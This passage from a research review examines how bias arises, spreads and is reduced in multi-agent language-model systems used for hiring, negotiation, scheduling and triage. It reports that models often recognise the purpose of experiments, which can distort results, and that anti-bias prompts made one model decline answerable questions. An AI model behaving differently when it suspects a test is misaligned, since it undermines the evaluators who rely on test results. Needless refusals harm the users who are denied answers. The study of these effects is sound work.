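Wu, Liu and colleagues also made the groups differ slightly. Each group was best at one class of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. Two models were asked afterwards which group was best at a job, and they were right 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. However, even a player who explored evenly would see only two or three hires per group in each class over 40 rounds, or five over 80, which is far too few to tell 90% from 75%. The models' beliefs were unreliable, but exploring more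 evenly might not have improved them much.

### Which remedies worked

The researchers tried to reduce stratification by changing the model's settings, the task and the instructions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Small reductions in most models, often within chance |
| More random word choice (higher temperature) | A clear reduction in one of four models, to 0.91 |
| Success rate of 10% instead of 90% | Lower, but Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 1.23 without reasoning (0.31 with it) |
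| Applicants' age and education added (refugee version) | Average reduction of 0.70 |
| Hair color and tattoo shape added (refugee version) | Average reduction of 0.42 |
| Appeals to fairness or shared values | Sometimes a reduction, much smaller than the bonus gave |
| Bonus for variety in hiring | Below random hiring for almost every model except Gemini |

A low success rate helps because failures force a player to try someone else. But this condition is artificial. With more realistic rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without. Extra facts about applicants help because the model can then attribute a success to something other than the applicant's group. Facts that seemed relevant to resettlement helped more than facts about tattoos.

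The bonus was by far the most effective remedy. It adds 1 / (1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group already hired in that class of job. Giving all ten vacancies in a class to one group earns a bonus of 2.9 points, while dividing them as evenly as possible among four groups earns 6.7. The expected points for successful hires are the same either way, so the bonus makes an even division the better strategy.

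The bonus therefore directly rewards the outcome the researchers wanted, so its success is little evidence of whether models can learn to explore. It also lowered the success rate in a test where each group really was suited to a different class of job. An employer would have to know that the groups were equally suited before using the bonus safely, and this can't be learned from a model that doesn't explore.

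### What a shared memory would add

All of this happened in a single agent with a memory, so it isn't amplification among interacting agents. The same tendency could have larger effects if several agents shared a record of past decisions.

Suppose a company has ten hiring agents, and each settles on a favourite among four groups when filling doctors' posts. It gives that group 70% of the posts and each of the others 10%. If every agent learns only from its own hires, the favourites will differ, and each group can expect about 25% of the posts across the company, give or take 8 points. If all ten learn from one shared log from the first day, they will probably settle on the same favourite, which then gets 70% of the posts everywhere, and an applicant turned away by one agent would have little chance with the next.

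A shared log could also help if the ten agents first learned separately and then pooled their records. The log would then include successful doctors from several groups, and could show that doctors from those groups had done equally well. No experiment described here has compared early and late sharing.

The closest study is *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025). Its agents have numbers instead of names. They are randomly assigned jobs, each with an 80% chance of success, and they see one another's results and talk about them. In some runs, a boss agent that can see the whole history then takes over assigning the jobs. At the end, the agents judge which jobs suit which colleagues. An index of how much they agreed was around 0.6 to 0.8 with a boss and 0.3 to 0.5 with random assignment.

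When a boss keeps giving one agent the same work, the record that everyone reads shows that agent succeeding mainly at that work. This would explain the extra agreement, and a shared hiring log could create the same kind of loop. But the stereotypes concern individual agents, so the study does not measure a gap between groups. A second analysis, in which a language model looked for stereotypes in the logs, is of little use because the model found them in 99% to 100% of runs, with or without a boss.

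*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 18 models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, the history of the earlier rounds added roughly 3.5 to 8 points to the advantage of the agent's own group. The favouritism extended to strangers with the same group label.

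Chen then replaced the real history with a scripted one, and the agents copied the behaviour in it. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the log showed everyone dividing points equally. When the log showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 models favoured the other group too.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided points evenly when they created their own history, which suggests that newer models don't always develop more bias, at least in this task. But when given a log in which each group had favoured itself, both models favoured their own group by almost 6 points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 0.8 points. Chen's agents belonged to the groups they were judging, unlike a hiring agent, so the comparison with hiring is loose. Still, the results suggest that replacing a biased model with an even-handed one may do little to reduce bias if the new model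 is given the old one's log.

### Agreeing on a word

Coordination can produce a bias even when the success of a decision doesn't depend on its merits. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) demonstrated this with the naming game, a standard model of how a population settles on a shared word.

In each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each names one option from a list. Both gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including what its partner chose. The prompt doesn't mention a population, and agents earn nothing for wider agreement. Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters still each settled on a single letter, as did populations of up to 200.

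Some letters won much more often than others, although each should have had the same chance. In two of the four models, this happened even though agents with no memory showed no detectable preference among the letters.

Limiting the choice to two letters, Q and M, made it possible to trace the source of the preference in Llama 3.1 70B. An agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. After one encounter, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so M's overall share was still about half (48.7%).

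Agents first favoured M over Q at their third choice. After playing M and then Q without a match either time, an agent chose M in 85% of cases, but after playing Q and then M without a match, it chose Q in only 45%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M's share rose to 56.3%. Agents then met M more often, so they matched on it and used it more, until the whole population used it.

The agents were neutral only while their memories were empty. The model itself responds unevenly to mirror-image histories, so a tester could find the bias by giving one agent invented histories. The bias is new in the sense that an ordinary test of first choices doesn't reveal it.

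An established word persisted, much as the hiring panel's scores stayed skewed after the biased evaluator returned to normal. Replacing it took a group of committed agents that always used the other word. This group had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which word was established. In Llama 3.1, the weaker word was so unstable that the population abandoned it without any committed agents.

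### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many with social meaning. They tested four models in populations of 24, with 1,000 runs for each pair. The table shows three pairs that came out the same way in Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

| Words | First choice of agents with no memory | Usual consensus | Effect |
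|---|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leaned towards "Mexican" | "Mexican", more strongly | Amplified |
| White, African | Neutral | "African" | Created |
| straight, gay | Leaned towards "straight" | "gay" | Reversed |

In the usual mathematical version of the game, an agent's preference stays fixed whatever it remembers, and a population can only amplify that preference. Populations of language models can also create or reverse a bias, because a model's choice depends on its history. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

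Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. GPT-4o agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Size can also change which label agents settle on. Llama's switch from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in populations of at least six.

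### Why large populations become predictable

To simulate thousands of agents, Flint and colleagues first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. With two words and a memory of up to five encounters, there are 1,365 possible histories, including the empty one. The simulated agents then drew their words from these probabilities, and the results were close to those of direct conversations with the models.

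The same probabilities feed a mean-field model, which tracks the share of agents with each memory instead of following individuals. Suppose 60% of agents have memory i and 10% have memory j. In a random pairing, the first agent has memory i and the second has memory j with probability 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. The recorded probabilities give the chance that the first agent leaves this encounter with some new memory k. Adding up all possible pairings gives the rate at which the share with memory k changes:

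dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. The first term subtracts the agents that had memory k before their encounters, and the double sum adds those that have it afterwards.

In a small population, a few chance matches can spread one word to everybody before the model's uneven responses have much effect. In a very large population, these chance effects cancel out and the equation describes the whole run. All such runs reach the same outcome because they all start with empty memories.

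Populations usually reach a state in which all agents' memories contain only the same word. The paper's 2025 preprint tests whether such a state is stable by introducing a few agents with different memories and calculating whether their number shrinks or grows. For most word pairs, either both words' states are stable or only the stronger word's is. If both are stable, the stronger word still wins because the empty starting point lies in its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to its state. Large Llama populations never settled on "less" or "more" because neither word's state was stable.

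These results apply to agents that meet in random pairs and see only their partner's choice. Flint and colleagues have not yet tested structured networks or populations that mix models. Size can have the opposite effect when agents see everyone's opinions. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes work in which larger communities of language models had more difficulty reaching consensus unless the models' language abilities were high. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), simplified models of agent societies that replace every agent with an average one work well when all agents react to the same signal, but can fail when each reacts only to its neighbours.

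### Do the models recognize the game?

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have learned coordination games from their training data and be reproducing the expected outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that every model they queried interpreted the game as having a single opponent. Repeating the first successful word would be the best strategy against one opponent, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different words.

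The reply is convincing about the bias, because nothing in the theory of coordination games favours M over Q. It is less convincing about the agreement, since a model that recognizes the game may well try harder to match its partner.

Models' recognition of experiments is a wider problem in this kind of research. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulated-society studies, found that current models identified the purpose of the experiment in 65% of cases. In its reruns of five studies with more realistic designs, several of the reported group effects shrank or vanished. The naming game was not among the five. The hiring game also comes from published psychology, so models may recognize it too, although a model that recognized a study of stereotyping would presumably stereotype less.

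### From words to people

The naming game has no applicants, so no gay person gains or loses when a population settles on "gay". The same preference would be harmful if the agents were choosing whom to dismiss. Flint Ashery and colleagues write that their notion of bias is "internal to the coordination process" and does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. They also warn that the preferences they recorded are specific to the task, and they name norms about gender and race as a subject for future work.

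The incentives also differ. The naming game rewards agents for matching and gives them no other basis for choosing, whereas a hiring panel has an applicant's file to read and usually gets no reward for agreeing. Small teams still drift towards agreement without a reward because agents defer to one another's reasons, but this is a different mechanism, which the naming game's thresholds don't describe.

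The game would be closer to real decisions if agents had to agree on how to describe people. For example, screening agents from many employers might exchange candidate summaries and have to agree whether to call a fourteen-month gap in employment a "career break" or an "unexplained absence". Either phrase could become standard for reasons unrelated to the candidates, and if such gaps are more common among women, the choice would affect women more. The effect might be modest in a team of three to five agents, judging by the 60% for three GPT-4o agents, but the outcome was certain with only two Llama agents, so a small team does not guarantee a modest effect.

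## Agents that act for opposing or competing parties

A job applicant may use a language model to write a résumé, and the employer may use one to read it. The two sides want different things, and neither controls the other's software. The same is true when agents negotiate a price or book appointments from the same calendar for different people. Outcomes can then differ between groups, such as men and women, because their members have different agents, even if every agent treats the groups alike.

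### When a model reads what a model wrote

A 2025 PNAS study by Laurito and colleagues tested whether models favour text written by models. It used 109 product descriptions, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries, each with one version by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models chose between the human version and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from the study's public records. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The study's preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), warns of implicit discrimination "against humans in general".

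Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a similar test on 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then compared it with the human one, seeing only the two summaries. The researchers measured bias as the share of choices for the model's own text minus the share for the human text. After they adjusted for length, tone and other writing features, the larger models scored 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o's score of 82 is equivalent to choosing its own summary about 91 times in 100.

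In a simulated shortlisting, five candidates each entered a pool twice, once with their own summary and once with one written by the screening model, and the model picked four of the ten résumés for interview. Depending on the occupation, the model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but the only model-written text in these comparisons was the screening model's own, so a general preference for model-written text would produce the same result. When they compared summaries from different models, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 12 to 15.5 points after adjustment, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's text to its own. Using Laurito and colleagues' data, Żatuchin estimated the added preference for a model's own text at 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from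 −0.8 to 4.6. An applicant would therefore gain much more from using a capable model than from guessing which model the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The table gives the bias in points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Told to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

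The vote looks better, but part of its effect may come from randomness in the extra votes. Two extra voters choosing at random would halve any preference of the main model, including a justified preference for the better résumé. The measured reductions of 60% to 71% are not far above that 50%.

### From a writing tool to a group gap

Suppose a screening model shortlists 20% of candidates who write their own résumés and 28% of equally qualified candidates who have a language model write theirs. If 80% of men and 50% of women use a language model, the screening model shortlists 26.4% of men and 24% of women. The gap of 2.4 percentage points is the difference in use (30 percentage points) multiplied by the advantage from use (8 percentage points). A test that changes only the name on each résumé would not detect this gap, because the screening model treats the same text alike under any name.

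Xu and colleagues warn that unequal access could widen existing inequalities, but they did not measure whether it does. Their résumés were anonymous, and every candidate in their simulation had both versions. Laurito and colleagues' texts were not about job applicants. The direction of the gap is also uncertain, because the preference for model-written text would help people writing in a second language if they use these tools more than others do.

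### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Which model each party has access to also matters when agents bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products such as electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price. OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and conceded the least as a seller, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall.

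The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the average discounts of the best and worst buyer models differed by only 2.6 percentage points. For a GPT-3.5 buyer, the choice of seller model changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. On these figures, shoppers with unequal agents would pay fairly similar prices, but all of them would pay more if the merchant had a stronger agent.

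Buyers' agents with large budgets settled too readily, and those with smaller budgets got bigger discounts on the same goods. A wealthy user might therefore have a better agent but lose some of the benefit by telling it how much it can spend.

It is also hard to tell in advance which agent is stronger. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of one model family, Qwen2.5, larger versions got better deals on both sides of the negotiation, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and performance. It also found that most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series.

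Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested how real people fared when AI agents of unequal strength traded for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees had $100 each, and Claude agents traded their belongings for a week in December 2025. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 each. By its figures, the stronger model, Opus, sold items for $2.68 more than the weaker Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less, each a little over a tenth of the average price. The people with weaker agents did not notice, so complaints would be a poor way to detect such a gap.

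A stronger agent can benefit the other side too. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026), people who delegated a negotiation to an AI gained slightly, and the people they dealt with gained as much or more. Whether both sides gain probably depends on the task. When two agents haggle over a single price, any money one side gains comes from the other, but a negotiation over several things may contain trades that both sides want.

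These results compare models and ways of using them, not demographic groups. They show how unequal agents could produce unequal prices, but not that women or ethnic minorities pay more. None of the experiments involved pay or loan terms.

### A negotiation over hospital resources

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents negotiate for three rounds over how to divide intensive care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight patients. The first agent drew on texts about one of six ethical theories. The second had either no such guidance or a biased instruction to put demographic groups ahead of clinical need. The six theories, two versions of the second agent and 50 sets of patients made 600 negotiations.

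One measure is the share of the worst-off patient's needs that a plan meets, where any amount of a resource counts as meeting the need. When the first agent followed John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off, its final plan scored 0.67 against the neutral opponent and 0.59 against the biased one. The neutral opponent's final plan scored 0.37, and the biased opponent's scored 0.06.

Chaki and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the system, because a joint allocation can be fair when neither agent's own allocation would be. Their figures don't show this, because the researchers scored each agent's final plan separately. The two plans also still differed widely after three rounds. The worst-off patient would have 59% of their needs at least partly met under the first agent's plan, compared with 6% under the biased agent's.

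The experiment does support judging the whole system, though for a different reason. Because the two agents' plans are incompatible, the hospital must choose one or combine them. The rule it uses could matter more to patients than either agent's output, and an audit of the two agents would not cover that rule.

The paper also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that no debate procedure can guarantee a fair result. The theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a certain set of conditions. Those conditions do not include equal treatment of demographic groups, so the theorem is of little use in judging whether a negotiation can avoid a gap between groups.

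### Many users, one calendar

Agents can also interfere with one another without any dispute. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In its four simulated settings, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers a queue for software changes, patients a clinic's calendar, and friends or colleagues an order or booking.

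The teams did worse than the single agent in all four, even when their agents could exchange messages. With Claude Opus 5, the teams achieved 30% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 64% for the single agent. In the software queue, the teams achieved 81% and the single agent 92%. In the group orders, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The team agent placing the order had usually been sent the request, but it often placed the order before the message reached its context.

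The clinic most closely resembles rationing a public service. It was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. Some patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, and for others the facts arrived over two to five calls. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Model | Separate agents, one call | Separate agents, several calls | Single agent, one call | Single agent, several calls |
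|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 44.8 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 56.9 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 44.9 | 89.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 67.9 | 92.1 | 76.3 |

With GPT-5.6-sol, scattered information lowered results by 36 points when patients had separate agents and by 4 points when one agent served everybody. If patients from one group more often had relatives calling for them, or needed several calls to explain a problem, separate agents could turn that difference into a large gap in care. Better instructions might prevent this. When the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers said and book before ending the call, Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% over all the scenarios, above the single agent's 84.3%.

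This link to group gaps is an inference, because Paliskara and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. In the computing setting, they used the Jain index to measure how evenly four users fared. The index is 1 when all four do equally well and 0.25 when only one gets anything. If two users achieve 80% of what they wanted and the other two achieve 40%, the index is 0.9, whether the two who did better are both men or a man and a woman.

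Having an agent can be a disadvantage. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. If agents handled most bookings for a scarce service in the same way, people without an agent could get better results.

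Similar agents crowd onto the same resource because they respond to the same information in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine jobs competing for two resources, one with room for six and the other with room for two. When agents running one model saw a record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger resource in every run, leaving the smaller one empty. Giving each agent a different private number and sending those with low numbers to the smaller resource improved the allocation in two models.

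### One model, ten employers

Identical responses are more serious for applicants when many employers screen with the same model. Ganesh and colleagues recount that Kleinberg and Raghavan wrote of "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021 and that Creel and Hellman wrote of an "algorithmic leviathan" in 2022. Bommasani and co-authors used the term "outcome homogenization", which here means that the same people receive the same bad outcome everywhere.

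Suppose ten firms each reject 60% of women and 50% of men. A woman who applies to all ten would receive four acceptances on average, however the firms decide, but her chance of being rejected by all ten depends heavily on whether they decide independently.

| | Women rejected by all ten | Men rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent decisions | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Five firms share one model, five decide independently | 4.7% | 1.6% |
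| All ten share one model | 60% | 50% |

Every firm has the same 10-point gap in all three rows, so ten separate audits would give the same results for each row. Yet the gap in total exclusion grows from half a point to 10 points. Homogenization would harm people even if each firm rejected men and women equally often. There would be no group gap, but every firm would reject the same individuals.

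The last row is an extreme case, because firms write different prompts and set different cutoffs, and a model may accept a candidate in one run and reject the same candidate in another. But buying from different suppliers does not recreate the conditions in the first row, because models from different companies can share many errors, as in Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings, or a racial bias, as in Wang and colleagues' triage study. Models from different companies also favor model-written text, so an applicant who writes without a model could be at a disadvantage with several suppliers' screening tools.

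None of these studies follows one applicant through several employers' systems. Doing so would directly show how close a real job market is to the bottom row.

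## Agent teams designed to reduce bias

Discussion among agents can also reduce bias. A second agent may flag a stereotype that the first one missed, especially if it runs on a different model. A critic agent can require a job-related reason and reject a verdict that lacks one. Alternatively, one agent can read the whole file and pass on a version that doesn't reveal the person's group. In the bookkeeping example, a critic might require a reason why a fourteen-month employment gap matters for keeping accounts, and the version passed to the manager agent might omit the applicant's sex.

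Researchers have built several agent teams to reduce bias, mostly with models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Their scores are now outdated, but the comparisons still help identify which part of a remedy reduced bias.

### Recognizing a stereotype and avoiding one

A model can recognize a stereotype in finished work and still produce it, which is a good argument for a separate critic. In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) had models divide tasks among small groups of fictional people, described only by name and sex. Half the tasks were stereotypically male, such as fixing computers, and half were stereotypically female, such as keeping a schedule. GPT-4 correctly judged whether completed assignments were biased 83% of the time, but 71% of the assignments it made itself followed the stereotype. Randomly giving one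 task each to two men and two women would follow the stereotype one time in six.

GPT-4 had also written the scenarios, so the 83% may overstate its performance. Mistral 7B's accuracy as a judge fell from 59% to 33% after training only on balanced assignments, because it then tended to answer that no bias was present.

In the team version, each agent plays one of the people, proposes an assignment, discusses it for two rounds and proposes again. The bias score is the share of assignments that match the stereotype minus the share that reverse it.

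| Model | One model, no team | Team's first answers | Team's last answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Bias rose during discussion in all three models, though hardly at all in Mistral. GPT-4's team still ended up much less biased than GPT-4 alone. Before discussion, its agents gave less stereotyped answers when they played a character, and discussion undid less than half of that improvement.

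Borah and Mihalcea then tried two remedies on 32 new scenarios. In self-reflection, each agent received a definition of implicit bias, sometimes with examples, then criticized and revised its own assignment. In fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further on labelled assignments. GPT-3.5 agents given both remedies, with examples for self-reflection, ended with a bias score of 0.01. Fine-tuning contributed more than self-reflection. The fine-tuned agents' first answers were already less biased, and discussion barely changed them, so little of the gain came from interaction. The experiment did not test whether a separate critic would do better with the same amount of computation.

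These decisions were about people, but the people had no qualifications to compare, so an even split was always the right answer. After self-reflection, GPT-4 reversed the stereotype more often than it followed it. This matters more today than it did in 2024, because many recent models already favour women in hiring tests. A critic that looks only for bias against women could make such a model favour them even more.

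### Keeping group labels from the decider

*Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes MOMA, a system that divides the work among agents that never debate. Given a question such as "A cashier and a lawyer were talking. Who did very well in high school?", a masking agent replaces the two occupations with symbols, and another agent answers the masked question. In a second version, a balancing agent restores the occupations and adds a favourable adjective to each, such as "knowledgeable" for the cashier and "friendly" for the lawyer.

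On BBQ, the benchmark of questions involving stereotypes, MOMA cut the bias score by up to 87.7%, and accuracy on questions with a definite answer fell by at most 6.8%. Prompting a single model reduced accuracy more. Five anti-bias prompts cut Llama 3 8B's bias by 65% on average, but they also cut its accuracy by 37%. Some of them made the model much more likely to decline or fail to answer, even when the text contained the answer.

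Xu and colleagues also tested whether extra computation alone would reduce bias. They tried taking the most common of one model's repeated answers, and they tried an ordinary debate with three agents and two rounds. On BBQ, the debate slightly increased bias. The table shows results from a second test, in which the model fills in a blank. Each figure is the percentage of choices that favoured the stereotype over its opposite, so 50 is ideal.

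| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 64.5 | 70.1 |
| Repeated answers and a vote | 72.2 | 66.5 |
| Debate | 69.2 | 68.1 |
| Masking | 48.9 | 51.3 |

The debate used 12.9 times as much computation as a single step-by-step answer and MOMA used 5.5 times as much, so computation can't explain MOMA's advantage. The advantage comes from removing the label before the answering step, not from interaction between agents. A single model should get much the same result by masking the question and then answering the masked version in a fresh prompt.

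The triage experiments support this for decisions about people, since removing race eliminated the gap only when it was done before the first answer. Wang and colleagues also eliminated the gap, with about the same accuracy, by averaging the team's decisions across versions of each patient with different races. Like the diverse-perspective ensemble, this gives every patient the same set of versions, so no agent has to recognize bias.

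The balancing agent would be much harder to defend in hiring, because adding an adjective such as "knowledgeable" to an applicant's file would invent a qualification. The same adjective is harmless in a puzzle about a cashier. Masking is also limited in hiring, because a résumé without a name can still reveal a person's group.

### What a second model adds

A team of different models might catch errors that copies of one model share. *A Multi-LLM Debiasing Framework* (Owens, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 5,305 BBQ questions that were hard for GPT-3.5. The correct answer was always that the text doesn't give enough information. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B answered separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to three rounds.

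The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number that reverse the stereotype, divided by the number of questions. Multiplying it by the number of questions gives the net count of stereotyped answers, which is easier to interpret.

| Subject of the stereotype | Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 984 | 214 | 130 |
| Nationality | 529 | 48 | 10 |
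| Religion | 112 | 22 | 7 |
| Sexual orientation | 77 | 1 | 0 |

The first three reductions are substantial. The last amounts to a difference of one answer, although the paper presents such results as eliminating bias entirely. The team made four errors on those 77 questions, and GPT-4 made one. Two of the team's errors followed the stereotype and two reversed it, so they cancelled out in the score.

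The gains may not have come from conversation. When GPT-4 worked alone, it had to answer with a single letter, whereas the team's members also had to explain their revised answers. Owens and colleagues report no result for Llama 3 alone or for GPT-4 with a second attempt, so the team may have done better because one member was better at these questions or because both models got a second attempt. Adding GPT-3.5 as a third member made the scores for age, nationality and religion worse than the pair's, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-3.5 had failed.

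In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) compared debate with self-reflection. Their models read short stories set in 75 countries and judged whether someone's behaviour fitted local etiquette. In the debates, two small models answered, commented on each other's answers and revised their own. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, decided.

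Over 21 pairs of models, the final answers were correct 76.3% of the time, compared with about 67% for the small models alone. The larger model was right 79.2% of the time without any debate, so asking it directly would usually have been better for anyone able to run it. A fairer test of debate leaves out the judge and compares the small models' own answers, which averaged about 71.7% correct after debating and 68.9% after reflecting alone. Debate added almost 3 points but also used more computation.

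The fairness gain was smaller. Ki and colleagues divided the accuracy for each cultural region by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so that 1 means parity. The average ratio was 0.905 when the models received only the country and the story, and 0.960 when the prompt also stated the relevant social norm. Self-reflection, in which one model reconsiders its own answer, raised the ratio to 0.969, and debate raised it to 0.972. Stating the norm therefore improved parity far more than debate did, and self-reflection achieved most of debate's additional gain. The best-known figure, 0.994, comes from one pair of models, Gemma 2 and Aya 23, which the researchers selected from the 21 pairs after seeing the results.

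Neither study involved decisions about people. The model's answers do not affect anyone in the etiquette stories, and a team that knows more about Egyptian table manners would not necessarily treat Egyptian applicants more fairly.

### Hiding who gave which answer

Anonymity addresses a different problem, the weight that agents give an answer because of its source. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, extended their earlier model of debate, in which an agent keeps a tally for each possible answer. Here the agent may add a different weight for its own previous answer than for a peer's. If the two disagree, the difference between its chance of adopting the peer's answer and its chance of keeping its own is

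Δ = [(a_peer − a_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total

where a is the existing tally for each answer, w is the weight added, and the total includes the new weights. Suppose an agent has 3 tallies for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. With equal weights of 2, it keeps its answer with probability 5/9 and switches with probability 4/9. If it gives the peer a weight of 3 and itself only 1, the probabilities reverse, although it has seen no better argument.

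An ordinary debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the others as other agents' opinions. The anonymous version lists them all as opinions from agents, in random order. With Qwen2.5 32B on medical exam questions, Δ fell from 0.608 under the ordinary prompt to 0.024 under the anonymous one. Agents that had been right adopted a wrong peer's answer 64% less often, while agents that had been wrong adopted a correct peer's answer only 15% less often.

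With the labels in place, agents favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. But when Batra and colleagues swapped labels, agents gave more weight to whatever the prompt presented as their own opinion. A designer therefore can't assume whether agents in a particular team will favour themselves or their peers. Anonymity doesn't always produce balance, either. On the medical questions, it moved Llama 3.1 8B from favouring its peer by 0.151 to favouring itself by 0.157.

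Accuracy stayed roughly the same, as Choi and colleagues expected from their theory. They tested knowledge and reasoning, with no demographic groups, so their "identity bias" means bias based on who wrote a response. Hiding authorship could plausibly help in a hiring panel where one agent is biased and the others defer to it, or where a persona such as "a Black person" changes an agent's influence. It would do little about a bias that all the agents share, because they would still read the biased objection.

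### Looking for bias instead of agreement

The remedies with the clearest gains changed what an agent had learned or what information it could see. Two remedies from other experiments were similar in that they added something from outside the agents' conversation. One paired a conventional statistical model with a judge, and the other gave a bonus for variety in repeated hiring.

This suggests why a team built to find bias could succeed where a team built to agree does not. If all the agents share a stereotype, a team that stops at agreement has no step that would catch it. A team that looks for bias also checks the agreed answer, and can reject it even if it is unanimous. On a BBQ question, a critic can point out that nothing in the text shows who got drunk. In the task assignments, it can count how many technical jobs went to men.

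A single résumé doesn't let a critic test for bias, just as a single version of a patient didn't in triage. If a screener marks a woman down for a gap in employment, a critic that demands a job-related reason will get one, and the reason may be sensible. To find the bias, the critic would need to see how the screener treated similar gaps in other files.

Telling agents to look for bias is not enough either, since the triage teams' gap usually widened when every agent received such a warning. The order of the steps may also matter, since the reflector's improvement in Li and colleagues' chain of functions did not last. A critic's correction may need to replace the original answer so that a later agent cannot go back to it.

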